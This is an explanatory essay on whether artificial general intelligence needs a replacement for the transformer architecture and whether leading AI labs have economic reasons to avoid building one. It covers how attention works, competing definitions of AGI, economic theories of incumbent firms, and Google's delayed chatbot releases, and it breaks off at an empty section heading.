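# Does general intelligence need a new AI architecture, and would frontier labs build one?

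## The question, and how a transformer works

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are about as broad as a human's, though researchers disagree over the exact definition. The leading AI models of 2026 appear to descend from one design, the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer is a kind of neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training. Developers have improved transformers largely by scaling them, which means adding weights, data and computing power without changing the basic design. Some researchers think scaling transformers will not be enough to reach AGI. Some also think the companies that have scaled them furthest have good commercial reasons to keep doing so.

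The architecture claim is that AGI needs a fundamentally new design, so no transformer will reach it, however large. The incentive claim is that the frontier labs, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable models, have reasons not to look for a replacement. Neither claim implies the other. Transformers might be unable to reach AGI while every lab searches for a replacement, because whoever finds one could win the market. Or the labs might neglect new designs, but the transformer turns out to be enough. Both claims must hold for a forecaster to conclude that the companies with the most money and computing power are badly placed to reach AGI.

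The claims also need different evidence. A transformer that reached AGI would refute the architecture claim, but an AGI with another design would not prove it, because a transformer might have reached AGI too. Failures of current models support the claim only to the extent that they result from the architecture rather than from too little training or the test conditions. For the incentive claim, evidence about motives needs to be checked against what the labs actually fund and build, because a company can have a reason to avoid something and do it anyway.

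### From text to prediction

A transformer takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. These pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for translation between English and German. The network uses a table to replace each token with a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. In their model, each embedding had 512 entries. Attention, the next operation, does not account for word order, so the network also needs information about each token's position. Their model supplied this by adding a pattern of sine and cosine values to each embedding.

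The embedding of "bank" is the same whether the text concerns a river or a loan. Attention is the step that changes a token's vector to suit its surroundings. For each token, the network multiplies the vector by three matrices of trained weights and so obtains three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search request, the key like the label on a file, and the value like the file's contents. The whole operation fits in one line:

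Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, with one row per token. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of a query and a key, calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. The number of entries in a key is d. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score in a row and divides each result by the row's total, which gives positive numbers that sum to 1.

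This example follows the token "bank" in the sequence "muddy", "river", "bank". Its query is (2, 0, 1, 1), so d is 4 and √d is 2. In each value, the first entry stands for landscape and the second for finance. These numbers are invented, and the entries in a real network seldom have such tidy meanings.

| Token | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | e to that power | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
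| muddy | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (1, 0) |
| river | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (4, 0) |
| bank | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (2, 2) |

The output for "bank" is the sum of the three values, each multiplied by its attention weight: 0.245 × (1, 0) + 0.665 × (4, 0) + 0.090 × (2, 2), or about (3.09, 0.18). One pass of attention has changed "bank" from equal parts landscape and finance to nearly all landscape, mostly because of "river".

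Without the division by 2, "river" would have received 0.867 of the weight instead of 0.665. The effect is mild here but grows with the length of the vectors, because a score is a sum of d terms, and if their signs are random its typical size is √d (Hanada 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*). With long vectors and no division, softmax would put almost all the weight on a single token, leaving very little signal for training.

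In a model that generates text, a token may draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the network sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. "Muddy", the first token, can therefore draw only on itself, while "bank", the last, can draw on all three. The network also runs several attention operations in parallel, each with its own matrices, because one set can hardly capture every relation between words. Hanada gives the example of the name Franklin, which should connect to DNA if the text is about Rosalind Franklin and to the hundred-dollar bill if it is about Benjamin Franklin. Researchers call these parallel operations heads, and the 2017 model had eight in each attention layer.

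After attention, each token's vector passes separately through a feed-forward layer. In the 2017 model, this layer expanded the vector from 512 entries to 2,048, set negative entries to zero and shrank the result back to 512. Attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward layer transforms it within each one. At these sizes, the feed-forward layer holds about twice as many weights as a block of attention. It also supplies most of the nonlinearity. Hanada notes that without nonlinearity, a deep stack of attention layers would gain little from its depth. The network also adds each step's input back to its output, so that the original token does not get lost, and rescales the numbers to keep training stable.

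A transformer repeats this pair of steps many times, once in each layer. Vaswani and colleagues used one stack of six layers to read the source sentence and another six to write the translation. OpenAI's GPT models, which continue a text instead of translating it, dropped the reading stack. The number of layers is fixed in advance, so the network does the same number of steps for an easy token as for a hard one. Because every query is compared with every key, a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons, and much of the search for alternatives is motivated by this growth.

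After the last layer, one more matrix turns the last token's vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. During training, the correct answer is the token that came next in the source text. The penalty, or loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave that token, so it is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.61 for one in a hundred. The training procedure adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over a huge amount of text. To generate text with the trained model, a program picks a token from the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

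By then the developers have frozen the weights. What a user types enters the network only as more tokens. These can change the attention weights, which the network computes afresh for every text. In Hanada's invented example about the discovery of DNA's structure, "Crick" draws on "Watson" with an attention weight of 0.31, which falls to 0.25 when Franklin's name is added to the text. But the trained matrices used to compute those figures don't change, and the network keeps nothing from the text once it is gone.

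### Architecture, training method and harness

People who argue about the architecture are often arguing about something else, such as the training method. The architecture is the network's fixed plan, which determines the operations it performs, their order, and what it can store. The training method is the procedure and objective that set the weights. Training can change a transformer's behaviour a great deal without changing its architecture. The same transformer can first learn to continue web pages and then, through further training that rewards good answers, learn to hold a conversation or write out long chains of working before it replies.

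The difference matters, for example, with frozen weights. Nothing in the attention formula stops a company from updating a model after release, so the objection that transformers cannot go on learning is, strictly speaking, about how companies train and run them. It becomes an objection to the architecture only with a further argument, for instance that new training in such a network tends to overwrite what it learned before.

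The harness is the software around a model that controls what the model sees and what it remembers between steps. Its effect can be very large. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model at the same reasoning setting scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar games when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 98.6% when another harness preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. A critic who saw only the lower score might well have blamed the network, even though its weights were the same in both runs.

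In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue for testing the whole system rather than trying to isolate the network, because developers often do not disclose how their systems work and the parts may be hard to separate. They accept that the intelligence credited to a model will then depend on its harness, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. That seems reasonable for measuring progress, but it makes the architecture claim harder to judge, because an outsider may not know which part of the system was responsible for a high or low score.

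### How big a change is a step change?

Transformers have already changed since 2017, so whether general intelligence needs a new architecture depends on how much change counts as new. The smallest changes alter individual components. Hanada describes two that are now common. Many recent models mark position by rotating the queries and keys, where the original added a pattern to the embeddings, and most since GPT-2 rescale the numbers before each step instead of after it. Hybrids change more, keeping some attention layers and replacing others with layers that need less computation, such as ones that carry a fixed-size summary instead of a record of every earlier token. A larger change is to replace attention altogether, as a pure state-space model does by relying on that fixed-size summary throughout. The largest change is a new way of learning, for example a system that keeps changing its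 own weights from experience after release.

A "step change" is most sensibly defined as the replacement of the transformer's core operation, attention. If altered components counted, the field would already have had several step changes, and the claim that general intelligence needs a new architecture would be true but uninteresting. Requiring a new way of learning would be too strict, because even a network without attention might not qualify. Hybrids fall just short because they keep some attention, though this is a judgement, and if AGI turned out to be a hybrid, both sides would probably claim to have been right. Looped networks, which run the same layers repeatedly, are also hard to place. They can give up the fixed number of steps per token while keeping attention, so they fall short under this definition.

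The scale includes new ways of learning, although these are changes in training method, because many who say that AGI needs a new architecture mean something like this. Genewein, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, draws a similar distinction in *What comes after AGI?* (2026), which lists "technological paradigm shifts" separately from the scaling of models and data. But the list covers routes from AGI to superintelligence, so it is not evidence that AGI itself requires such a shift.

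### What would count as AGI

In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. The same month, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called such declarations premature (Constantin, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, 2026).

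ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI series of tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The idea goes back to François Chollet, who created the first of those tests. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. By this standard, a program that plays superb chess after millions of practice games has not shown much intelligence, despite its great skill.

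Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, defined AGI in an interview published by CMSWire as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities" humans can exhibit, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. He thinks it should be able to come up with a breakthrough conjecture as well as solve one. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test" for this level of intelligence.

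Legg distinguishes "minimal AGI" from full AGI. According to The Decoder, in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole human range, up to creating new scientific theories and symphonies, which is close to what Hassabis means by "AGI".

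Economic definitions are based on work rather than abilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines general intelligence much as OpenAI's charter does, as systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. The study distinguishes this from "transformative AI", which means systems that change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A system could meet the first standard in a laboratory years before it met the second. It could also meet the first despite odd gaps in its abilities, provided the gaps did not matter for most jobs.

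None of these definitions mentions attention layers or any other mechanism. Burnell and colleagues exclude mechanism on principle. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and propose to compare a system's results in each with those of a representative sample of adults. The definition therefore determines which behaviour is required, but whether a given design can produce that behaviour is an empirical question.

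A transformer with frozen weights might someday do most economically valuable work as well as the people now paid for it, yet start each job with no memory of the last one beyond some notes in its harness, and never have had an important scientific idea. This system would be AGI by the economic definition, which would make the claim that AGI needs a new architecture false, but it would not be AGI by Hassabis's definition, which would leave the claim open. Under ARC Prize's definition, the answer would depend on whether the system learns unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person would, and on whether skills stored in its notes count as its own. Whether it meets Legg's definition of minimal AGI is harder to judge than it looks, since learning on the job is one of the things people typically do.

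Forecasts are just as sensitive to the choice of target. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The two targets sound nearly alike, but the dates are 69 years apart. Some of that gap reflects the time it takes to put a capability to use.

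## 1962–2017: economists on why established firms are slow to adopt new designs

The incentive claim about AI companies is a case of an argument that economists first made about firms in general. A firm that already profits from one design has less to gain from a better one than a newcomer that earns nothing. But economists have also found reasons for an established firm, or incumbent, to move faster than a newcomer, so whether the claim holds depends on which reasons apply.

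### What the incumbent already earns

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) compared a monopolist that would use a cost-saving invention itself with an outsider who would license it to an industry of many competing firms. If the monopolist's profit is P before the invention and P′ after it, the monopolist gains only P′ − P, because the new profit replaces the old one. If the invention cuts costs far enough, the outsider can set a royalty that earns all of P′. Economists now call the monopolist's disadvantage the replacement effect.

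The outsider cannot charge as much for a smaller improvement, because firms would return to the old method if the royalty exceeded the saving. The outsider then collects the saving on every unit the competitive industry sells. Arrow proved that this is still more than the monopolist would gain, since a monopolist limits output to keep its price up and so makes the saving on fewer units.

The monopolist's disadvantage grows with the size of the invention until it reaches P and then stays constant, so it becomes a smaller share of the prize as the prize grows further. If P is 10 and P′ is 50, the outsider has a quarter more to gain than the monopolist (50 against 40). If P′ is 1,000, the difference is about 1%. The replacement effect is therefore a weak reason for a monopolist to ignore a design it expects to produce general intelligence, and a better reason to ignore one that would only make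 existing products cheaper.

Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent for the monopolised market. If newcomers could still challenge a firm's temporary lead with their own inventions, he considered the situation closer to the competitive case. He also thought size helped, because research is risky and nobody will insure it, but a corporation with many small projects can absorb the failures.

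Richard Gilbert and David Newbery (1982) argued that a monopolist may outspend its rivals in the race for a patent even if it is worse at research, as Salant (1982) explains in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*. The monopolist is defending its existing profit, while a newcomer that wins the patent can hope only for a share of a market in which the two compete.

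Suppose an incumbent earns 10 a year and would earn 14 with a new design. If an entrant gets the design first, the entrant earns 6 and the incumbent's profit falls to 3. An incumbent that faces no threat gains 4 from the design, less than the entrant's 6. If development cost the equivalent of 5 a year, the entrant would develop the design and the incumbent would not. But an incumbent that is certain to lose the race by waiting gains 11 from the design, because it would otherwise earn 3 instead of 14.

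Most real cases lie between these two. Let p be the probability that an entrant introduces the design if the incumbent does not. An incumbent that waits can expect 10 − 7p, so it gains 14 − (10 − 7p), or 4 + 7p, by moving first.

| Chance of entry if the incumbent waits | Incumbent's gain from moving first | Entrant's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 6 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 6 |
| 29% | 6.0 | 6 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 6 |
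| 100% | 11.0 | 6 |

The prediction reverses at p = 2/7, or about 29%, with the entrant having more to gain below that point and the incumbent above it. Different numbers would move the point, but one always exists if the incumbent would gain less than the entrant without a threat and a single firm with the new design would earn more than two rivals combined (here 14 against 6 + 3).

The example also assumes that the incumbent keeps the entrant out by moving first. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, describe Gilbert and Newbery's model as a race in which chance plays no part and even a tiny lead deters a rival. The incumbent can have much less reason to develop the design if the entrant will arrive with it anyway. If an incumbent that also had the design would then earn 5, it gains only 2 by developing it. Moving first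 may keep a rival out if the design is patented, but not if anyone can copy it.

Salant objected that the result also assumes firms can't sell patents. If they can, the more efficient entrant always wins the race. An incumbent might then sensibly leave the research to others and buy the patent, which would look much like neglect to outsiders.

In all these cases the incumbent acts on its own estimate of p. If it puts the chance of entry at 5% when the true figure is 50%, it calculates a gain of 4.35 instead of 7.5 and wrongly declines to spend 5 on development. This arithmetic shows the loss from such a mistake but doesn't explain why an experienced firm would make one.

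### Designs that firms misread

Henderson and Clark's *Architectural Innovation* (1990) traces such mistakes to the way firms organise their engineers. It defines a product's architecture as the way its parts fit together. For a maker of ceiling fans, a better motor is an incremental change. Central air conditioning is a radical change, and the firm would see at once that it lacked the skills to make it. A portable fan is an architectural innovation, because the blade, motor and controls are familiar but affect one another differently in a small machine that stands in the room.

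In a young industry, engineers try many designs. Early cars had petrol, steam or electric engines, and some had tillers instead of steering wheels. Once one design becomes standard, firms stop studying the others and organise themselves around its parts. A fan company, for example, sets up a motor group and a blade group, which learn what to ask each other and what to ignore. This saves effort as long as the parts fit together in the same way. When that changes, the groups keep talking, but perhaps about the wrong things, and the firm may not find out until the product fails.

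Henderson and Clark studied the makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that position the mask through which light prints a circuit onto a silicon wafer. They collected cost and sales data on every development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The industry went through four rearrangements of this kind, and each time a new firm took the lead.

In 1973 Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners, which hold the mask against the wafer. The next generation held the mask slightly above the wafer to avoid damage, so the mechanism that set the gap had to be very precise. Kasper was the first to make a contact aligner that could also hold this gap, but it used a slightly modified version of its old mechanism. When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed the customers' processing, which had been the main cause of trouble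 with its earlier machines. Its engineers then examined a rival machine from Canon, judged it by the standards they used for contact aligners, and dismissed it as a copy. Canon took 67% of sales in the new generation, and Kasper left the industry in 1981.

Kasper, like nearly every established firm Henderson and Clark studied, invested heavily in the next generation and still did badly. Research spending is therefore poor evidence that an incumbent will keep its lead. Inventing the technology is not enough either. In the mid-1950s RCA's engineers built a prototype of a portable transistor radio, but the company saw little reason to pursue it. Sony entered the American market with such radios, using technology it had licensed from RCA. Google would later be in a similar position, having invented the transformer.

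This evidence cannot show how common the pattern is, because Henderson and Clark chose the industry partly for the examples it offered. Kasper also had trouble with automatic alignment, high-volume manufacturing and repeated changes of top management.

The theory also applies less well to neural networks than the word "architecture" suggests. If a lab replaced attention with another operation and changed nothing else in the network, Henderson and Clark would probably call the change modular, like adding digital dialling to an otherwise unchanged telephone. Their theory would give little reason to expect a leading lab to misunderstand such a change. A model that kept learning after release would be closer to the cases they studied, because training, testing and serving customers would no longer be separate jobs.

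In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) described how a firm divides its effort between exploitation, which improves what it already does, and exploration, which looks for something different. Exploitation usually brings results sooner and more predictably, so a firm that learns from its results does more of it, gets better at it, and finds exploration even less attractive by comparison. This explanation doesn't require the firm to have a monopoly or misunderstand the product. March concluded that this kind of adaptation is likely to work in the short run but be "self-destructive in the long run".

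Arrow had already argued that early in a line of research there is little basis for choosing between approaches, so it makes sense to start many and drop the weak ones as results come in. A firm that follows its short-term returns will tend to start too few. March also considered organisational practices that might counter this tendency. A firm may avoid it by setting aside money for exploration and protecting that money when results are slow.

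### Disk drives

Christensen (1997), in *The Innovator's Dilemma*, blamed established firms' slowness on listening to customers, which managers usually count as a virtue. He assembled the specifications of every disk drive introduced between 1975 and 1994 and recorded which firms were first with each new technology. Established firms led every time a technology improved drives for the customers they already had, even when these "sustaining" technologies were difficult and expensive to develop. IBM and its rivals, for example, each spent more than $100 million on thin-film recording heads.

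They fell behind on drives that were at first worse for those customers, which Christensen called "disruptive". His comparison of typical drives from 1981 shows why an incumbent might have turned one down:

| | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 megabytes | 10 megabytes |
| Access time | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |
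| Price | $3,000 | $2,000 |

Minicomputer makers, who bought the larger drive, wanted 40 to 60 megabytes and had no use for the smaller one. Desktop computer makers, then a new market, wanted a light, cheap drive. But the capacity of the smaller drives grew by about 50% a year, while the capacity a typical minicomputer needed grew by about 25%. At those rates, a sixfold gap closes in about ten years. A firm that asked only whether its customers wanted the new drive now would correctly conclude that they didn't, and would still lose the market as the smaller drives caught up with their needs.

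The same thing happened to Seagate, which had introduced the 5.25-inch drive. In early 1985 its engineers showed customers working prototypes of a 3.5-inch drive. The customers wanted at least 40 megabytes and the prototypes held 20, so Seagate's executives cancelled the drive. By the time Seagate shipped a 3.5-inch drive in 1988, the industry had already sold nearly $750 million worth.

When established firms did build smaller drives, the drives performed as well as the newcomers' did. This is hard to reconcile with Henderson and Clark's explanation, because the firms' engineers evidently understood the new arrangement. The replacement effect does not fit perfectly either. Many early buyers of small drives had never bought large ones, so at first the established firms had few existing sales to lose. Christensen did allow that the fear of losing existing sales could become self-fulfilling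 if a firm waited until the new drives had reached its main market.

Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, used the same industry to measure how much three forces mattered: the replacement effect (which he calls cannibalisation), the motive to pre-empt rivals, and differences in the cost of innovating. His 2013 draft describes 1,378 yearly records on firms from an industry with 178 manufacturers. Only about half of the incumbents ever moved to the next size of drive, and those that did moved about two years after the entrants.

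He studied the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. He used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers would switch from one size to the other. From this and a model of competition, he inferred what firms would earn with any given number of rivals. He then estimated the one-off costs of innovating, separately for incumbents and entrants, that best explained when firms had entered, switched or left. He could then simulate the industry's history with firms that ignored one of the three forces.

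Cannibalisation explained at least 57% of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants. Igami also found that incumbents were slower to innovate even though they could do so much more cheaply than entrants and had strong motives to pre-empt them. So the threat of entry did not reverse the prediction here, although it does in the worked example. One likely reason is that no firm could keep so many rivals out by moving first.

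The 57% figure depends on the model, which assumes that firms foresee how the industry may develop and choose whatever is most profitable. The model therefore doesn't separately account for executives who misread a product, and it can include organisational inertia only as a higher cost of innovating. Igami suggests that much of what researchers had taken for inertia may have been cannibalisation. If so, the drive makers were less foolish than they appear in Christensen's account, and some delayed because it was profitable to do so.

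Outside the industry, Igami and Yang (2016) found that the trade-off between cannibalisation and pre-emption helped to shape the spread of hamburger chains in Canada. A new outlet can take customers from the chain's existing ones, but it can also keep a competitor away. The two forces therefore seem general, although the finding is weak evidence of how they balance in an industry that is changing its technology.

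### Disputes over Christensen's cases

In *The Disruption Machine*, the historian Jill Lepore (2014) argued that disruption theory did not meet the conditions of historical proof. According to Slate's (2014) summary of her criticisms, Seagate, for example, remained a leading firm. This counts against the idea that delay is fatal, but Seagate did delay adopting a new design. Less of the theory has to be true to predict whether incumbents will be late than to predict whether they will survive.

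In a passage reprinted by Longreads, she accused the theory's advocates of arguing in a circle. If an established company fails, they say it did not disrupt, and if it succeeds, they say it has not failed yet. Michael Raynor, who wrote a later book with Christensen, replied in Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples* that the theory had developed through constant questioning. Advocates would answer the charge of circularity better by naming the disruptive product before the outcome is known.

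Christensen and Joseph Bower wrongly predicted that firms which stayed with 2.5-inch drives would lose out to makers of 1.8-inch drives. When an executive at the drive maker Conner disagreed, they told him he was making the mistake they were warning about. Their theory did correctly predict that entrants would be the first to sell the new drives. According to Christensen, entrants held 98% of the market for 1.8-inch drives by 1995, and the largest early use was in portable heart monitors. But that market never grew into the main one, and by 2015 nobody made the drives any more.

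King and Baatartogtokh (2015), in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, checked 77 cases that Christensen and Raynor had used as examples. They surveyed and interviewed 79 experts, and did not mention disruption until the end of each conversation. According to the experts, incumbents had been steadily improving their products in 53 cases, had gone beyond what customers needed in 17, could have responded to the newcomer in 47, and had floundered in 48. Only seven cases (9%) met all four conditions.

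The 9% figure understates how well the theory applies to the present question. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) objected that the study read the theory very literally. The second condition alone excludes 60 of the 77 cases because it requires that incumbents had given customers more than they needed, but an incumbent can be late without having done so. The 30 cases in which incumbents could not have responded are more damaging to the theory, because lack of ability, rather than incentives, held those firms back. All 77 cases were also Christensen and Raynor's own examples, so the theory should have fitted them unusually well.

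King and Baatartogtokh found other explanations for many of the cases. In at least 30% of them, incumbents had tried new ideas as readily as anyone, but there were so many newcomers that one of them was likely to find the best idea first. One expert thought managers usually chose well, with firms that had the right abilities adopting the new technology and weaker ones making what money they could from the old market while it lasted. Scholars have still not settled the theory's terms, and Konno (2026) offered another definition of disruptive innovation after a close reading of 149 documents.

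### When each theory predicts delay

Each theory predicts delay only under certain conditions, which an outsider can look for in any industry, including the one that now builds transformers:

- Arrow's replacement effect requires a new design that would take sales from a profitable old one. The old profit must be large compared with what the new design would earn, and the incumbent must think it unlikely that anyone else will introduce it.
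- Gilbert and Newbery's argument predicts speed, so an incumbent will delay only if something blocks it. Entry may look unlikely, moving first may not keep rivals out, or the firm may expect to buy the design later.
- For Henderson and Clark, the parts must stay familiar while the way they interact changes. The firm's teams and tests must also reflect the old arrangement. Heavy spending on the new design does not rule this out.
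- March's argument applies where improving the current design still brings quicker and surer returns than searching for another, and where managers let those returns decide the budget without protecting any money for exploration.
- Christensen's theory needs a product that is at first worse by the measures the incumbent's main customers care about, but good enough for someone else. The incumbent must choose its projects by what those main customers want. For the delay to cost it the main market, the new product must also improve faster than their needs grow.

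## 2017–2022: the transformer replaces recurrent networks, and Google is slow to sell it

Modern language AI has completely changed architecture once. From 2017 onwards, transformers replaced recurrent networks, which had been the standard design for processing text. This change bears on both claims because it shows what a new design had to do better to replace the old one, and how Google, the large company that invented it, behaved afterwards.

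### Reading one token at a time

A recurrent network reads a text in order and summarizes what it has read in a vector of fixed length, called the state. At each token, the network combines the state with the token's embedding to produce a new state, from which it can predict the next token. Kaiser (2025), in *Learning Powerful Models*, compares the network to a snail that carries a fixed quantity of numbers in its stomach however far it travels. Kaiser was one of the transformer's eight inventors and later moved to OpenAI.

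This design tends to lose distant information. For the first word of a text to affect the fifty-first, some trace of it has to survive 50 updates of the state. If each update preserves 90% of the trace, only about 0.5% is left at the end. Training suffers too, because the signal that corrects the weights has to travel back along the same path.

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network from the 1990s that reduces this loss with gates, which are small sets of trained weights. At each step, the gates control how much stored information to keep, how much new information to add and how much of the stored information to use. If they preserve 99% of a trace at each update, 60% survives 50 updates, but only 0.004% survives 1,000. A long text also still has to fit into the same fixed number of entries as a short one.

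Recurrent networks are also slow to train. The state after token 50 depends on the state after token 49, so a chip with thousands of processors cannot start on one token until it has finished the one before. Engineers can train on many sentences at once, but Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that fewer fit in memory as the sentences get longer.

Attention removes both limits. Any token can draw on any earlier one in a single step, however far back it is. And because the whole text is already known during training, the network can process every position at once, though it still has to generate text one token at a time. Researchers had been adding attention to recurrent networks for several years before 2017, and the new proposal that year was to drop the recurrence.

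Whether attention or recurrence takes less computation depends on the length of the text. With n tokens and vectors of d entries, a recurrent layer needs roughly n × d² operations and an attention layer roughly n² × d. For a sentence of 50 tokens and vectors of 512 entries, that is about 13 million operations for recurrence and 1.3 million for attention. For a text of 5,000 tokens, it is about 1.3 billion for recurrence and 13 billion for attention. Attention therefore began with an advantage in translation, where sentences are short. A transformer must also store vectors for every earlier token, while a recurrent network's state stays the same size.

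### What the new design did better

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on two standard translation tasks. The usual score, BLEU, measures how much a program's wording overlaps with human translations, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the table below, GNMT is Google's recurrent system, MoE is a recurrent system with specialised sub-networks, and ConvS2S uses convolution, which combines neighbouring words. Computation is measured in quintillions (10¹⁸) of arithmetic operations.

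| System | BLEU, English to German | BLEU, English to French | Training cost, German | Training cost, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 39.9 | 23 | 140 |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 | 150 |
| MoE | 26.0 | 40.6 | 20 | 120 |
| Transformer, small | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 | 23 |

The large transformer, which trained for three and a half days on eight graphics chips, beat every earlier system in both German and French, including ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. Training it took as much computation as training GNMT for German, but only a sixth as much for French. The small transformer trained for 12 hours, using a seventh of GNMT's computation for German, and beat all the earlier systems in that language. In French, it scored below every other system in the table.

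Translating single sentences is a poor test of memory for distant text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI ran a better test in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size on the same web text, in passages of 1,024 tokens, and measured how well each network predicted the tokens at different points in a passage. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers near the beginning but could not match them later on. This is what we would expect if the LSTM's weakness is its fixed-size state, since there is little to remember early in a passage.

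The comparison matched networks by their number of weights, but networks with the same number of weights can need different amounts of computation. Adding layers, the usual way to enlarge a network, may also have worked poorly for LSTMs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer LSTMs at every size tested.

Transformers replaced recurrent networks because they made better use of the available chips and of long texts. None of these results proved that recurrent networks could not have kept improving. A design that does more with the same hardware could replace the transformer in the same way, even if a large enough transformer could have reached AGI. The precedent therefore makes another change of architecture more plausible, but it doesn't show that AGI needs one.

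### Google keeps its chatbots inside

Google was quick to use the transformer. In 2018 it released BERT, a model built from the half of the transformer that reads text, which made it suited to interpreting sentences rather than writing them. Abril (2019), in *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here's How*, reported on 25 October 2019 that the company had begun using BERT in its search engine. Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* said the change affected one in ten English-language searches in the United States and called it the biggest advance in five years. Previously, someone who asked whether a Brazilian traveller to the USA needed a visa got pages for Americans visiting Brazil, because the system did not account for the importance of "to".

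Around 2018 Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, began building a chatbot as a side project. It became Meena, a transformer with 2.6 billion weights. He and his colleagues presented it in January 2020 in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), where he used the surname Adiwardana. They asked people to judge whether each of Meena's replies made sense and was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would fit almost anything. Meena averaged 79% on the two measures, compared with 86% for humans, and was 23 percentage points ahead of existing chatbots.

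Google did not let the public try Meena. Adiwardana and Luong (2020), in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, attributed this to the difficulty of ensuring safety and avoiding bias, and said Google might share the model with researchers in the coming months. The fullest internal account is *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox Business. According to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, the team wanted at least a limited release, but Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

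Noam Shazeer, another of the transformer's inventors, joined the project, which grew into a larger model called LaMDA. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of two conversations in which LaMDA spoke as Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. 9to5Google noted that no product used it yet, although Google intended it for Search, Workspace and its voice assistant. De Freitas and Shazeer had been trying to get it into the assistant since 2020. Pichai asked them to stay but would not promise a public release, and in late 2021 they left to found the chatbot company Character. Google considered releasing a version in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who believed LaMDA was sentient, says Google dropped the plan when his views caused internal controversy.

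All eight of the 2017 paper's authors eventually left Google. Illia Polosukhin left in 2017, and Aidan Gomez co-founded the language-model company Cohere in 2019. Shazeer, Kaiser, Ashish Vaswani, Niki Parmar and Jakob Uszkoreit left in 2021, and Llion Jones in 2023. Uszkoreit started a company to design RNA medicines, and Polosukhin's start-up turned to blockchains, so the departures don't by themselves prove that Google wasted its invention, as people often claim. Shazeer is the clearest case of an author leaving because Google would not release a product. He later said that he and De Freitas thought they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

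OpenAI released ChatGPT, also a transformer, on 30 November 2022. Google announced a rival, Bard, less than ten weeks later, the day before Microsoft showed OpenAI's technology in its Bing search engine. Bard's first demonstration went badly enough that employees questioned Pichai about the company's plans at a staff meeting in March (Mollman, 2023).

### Why Google waited

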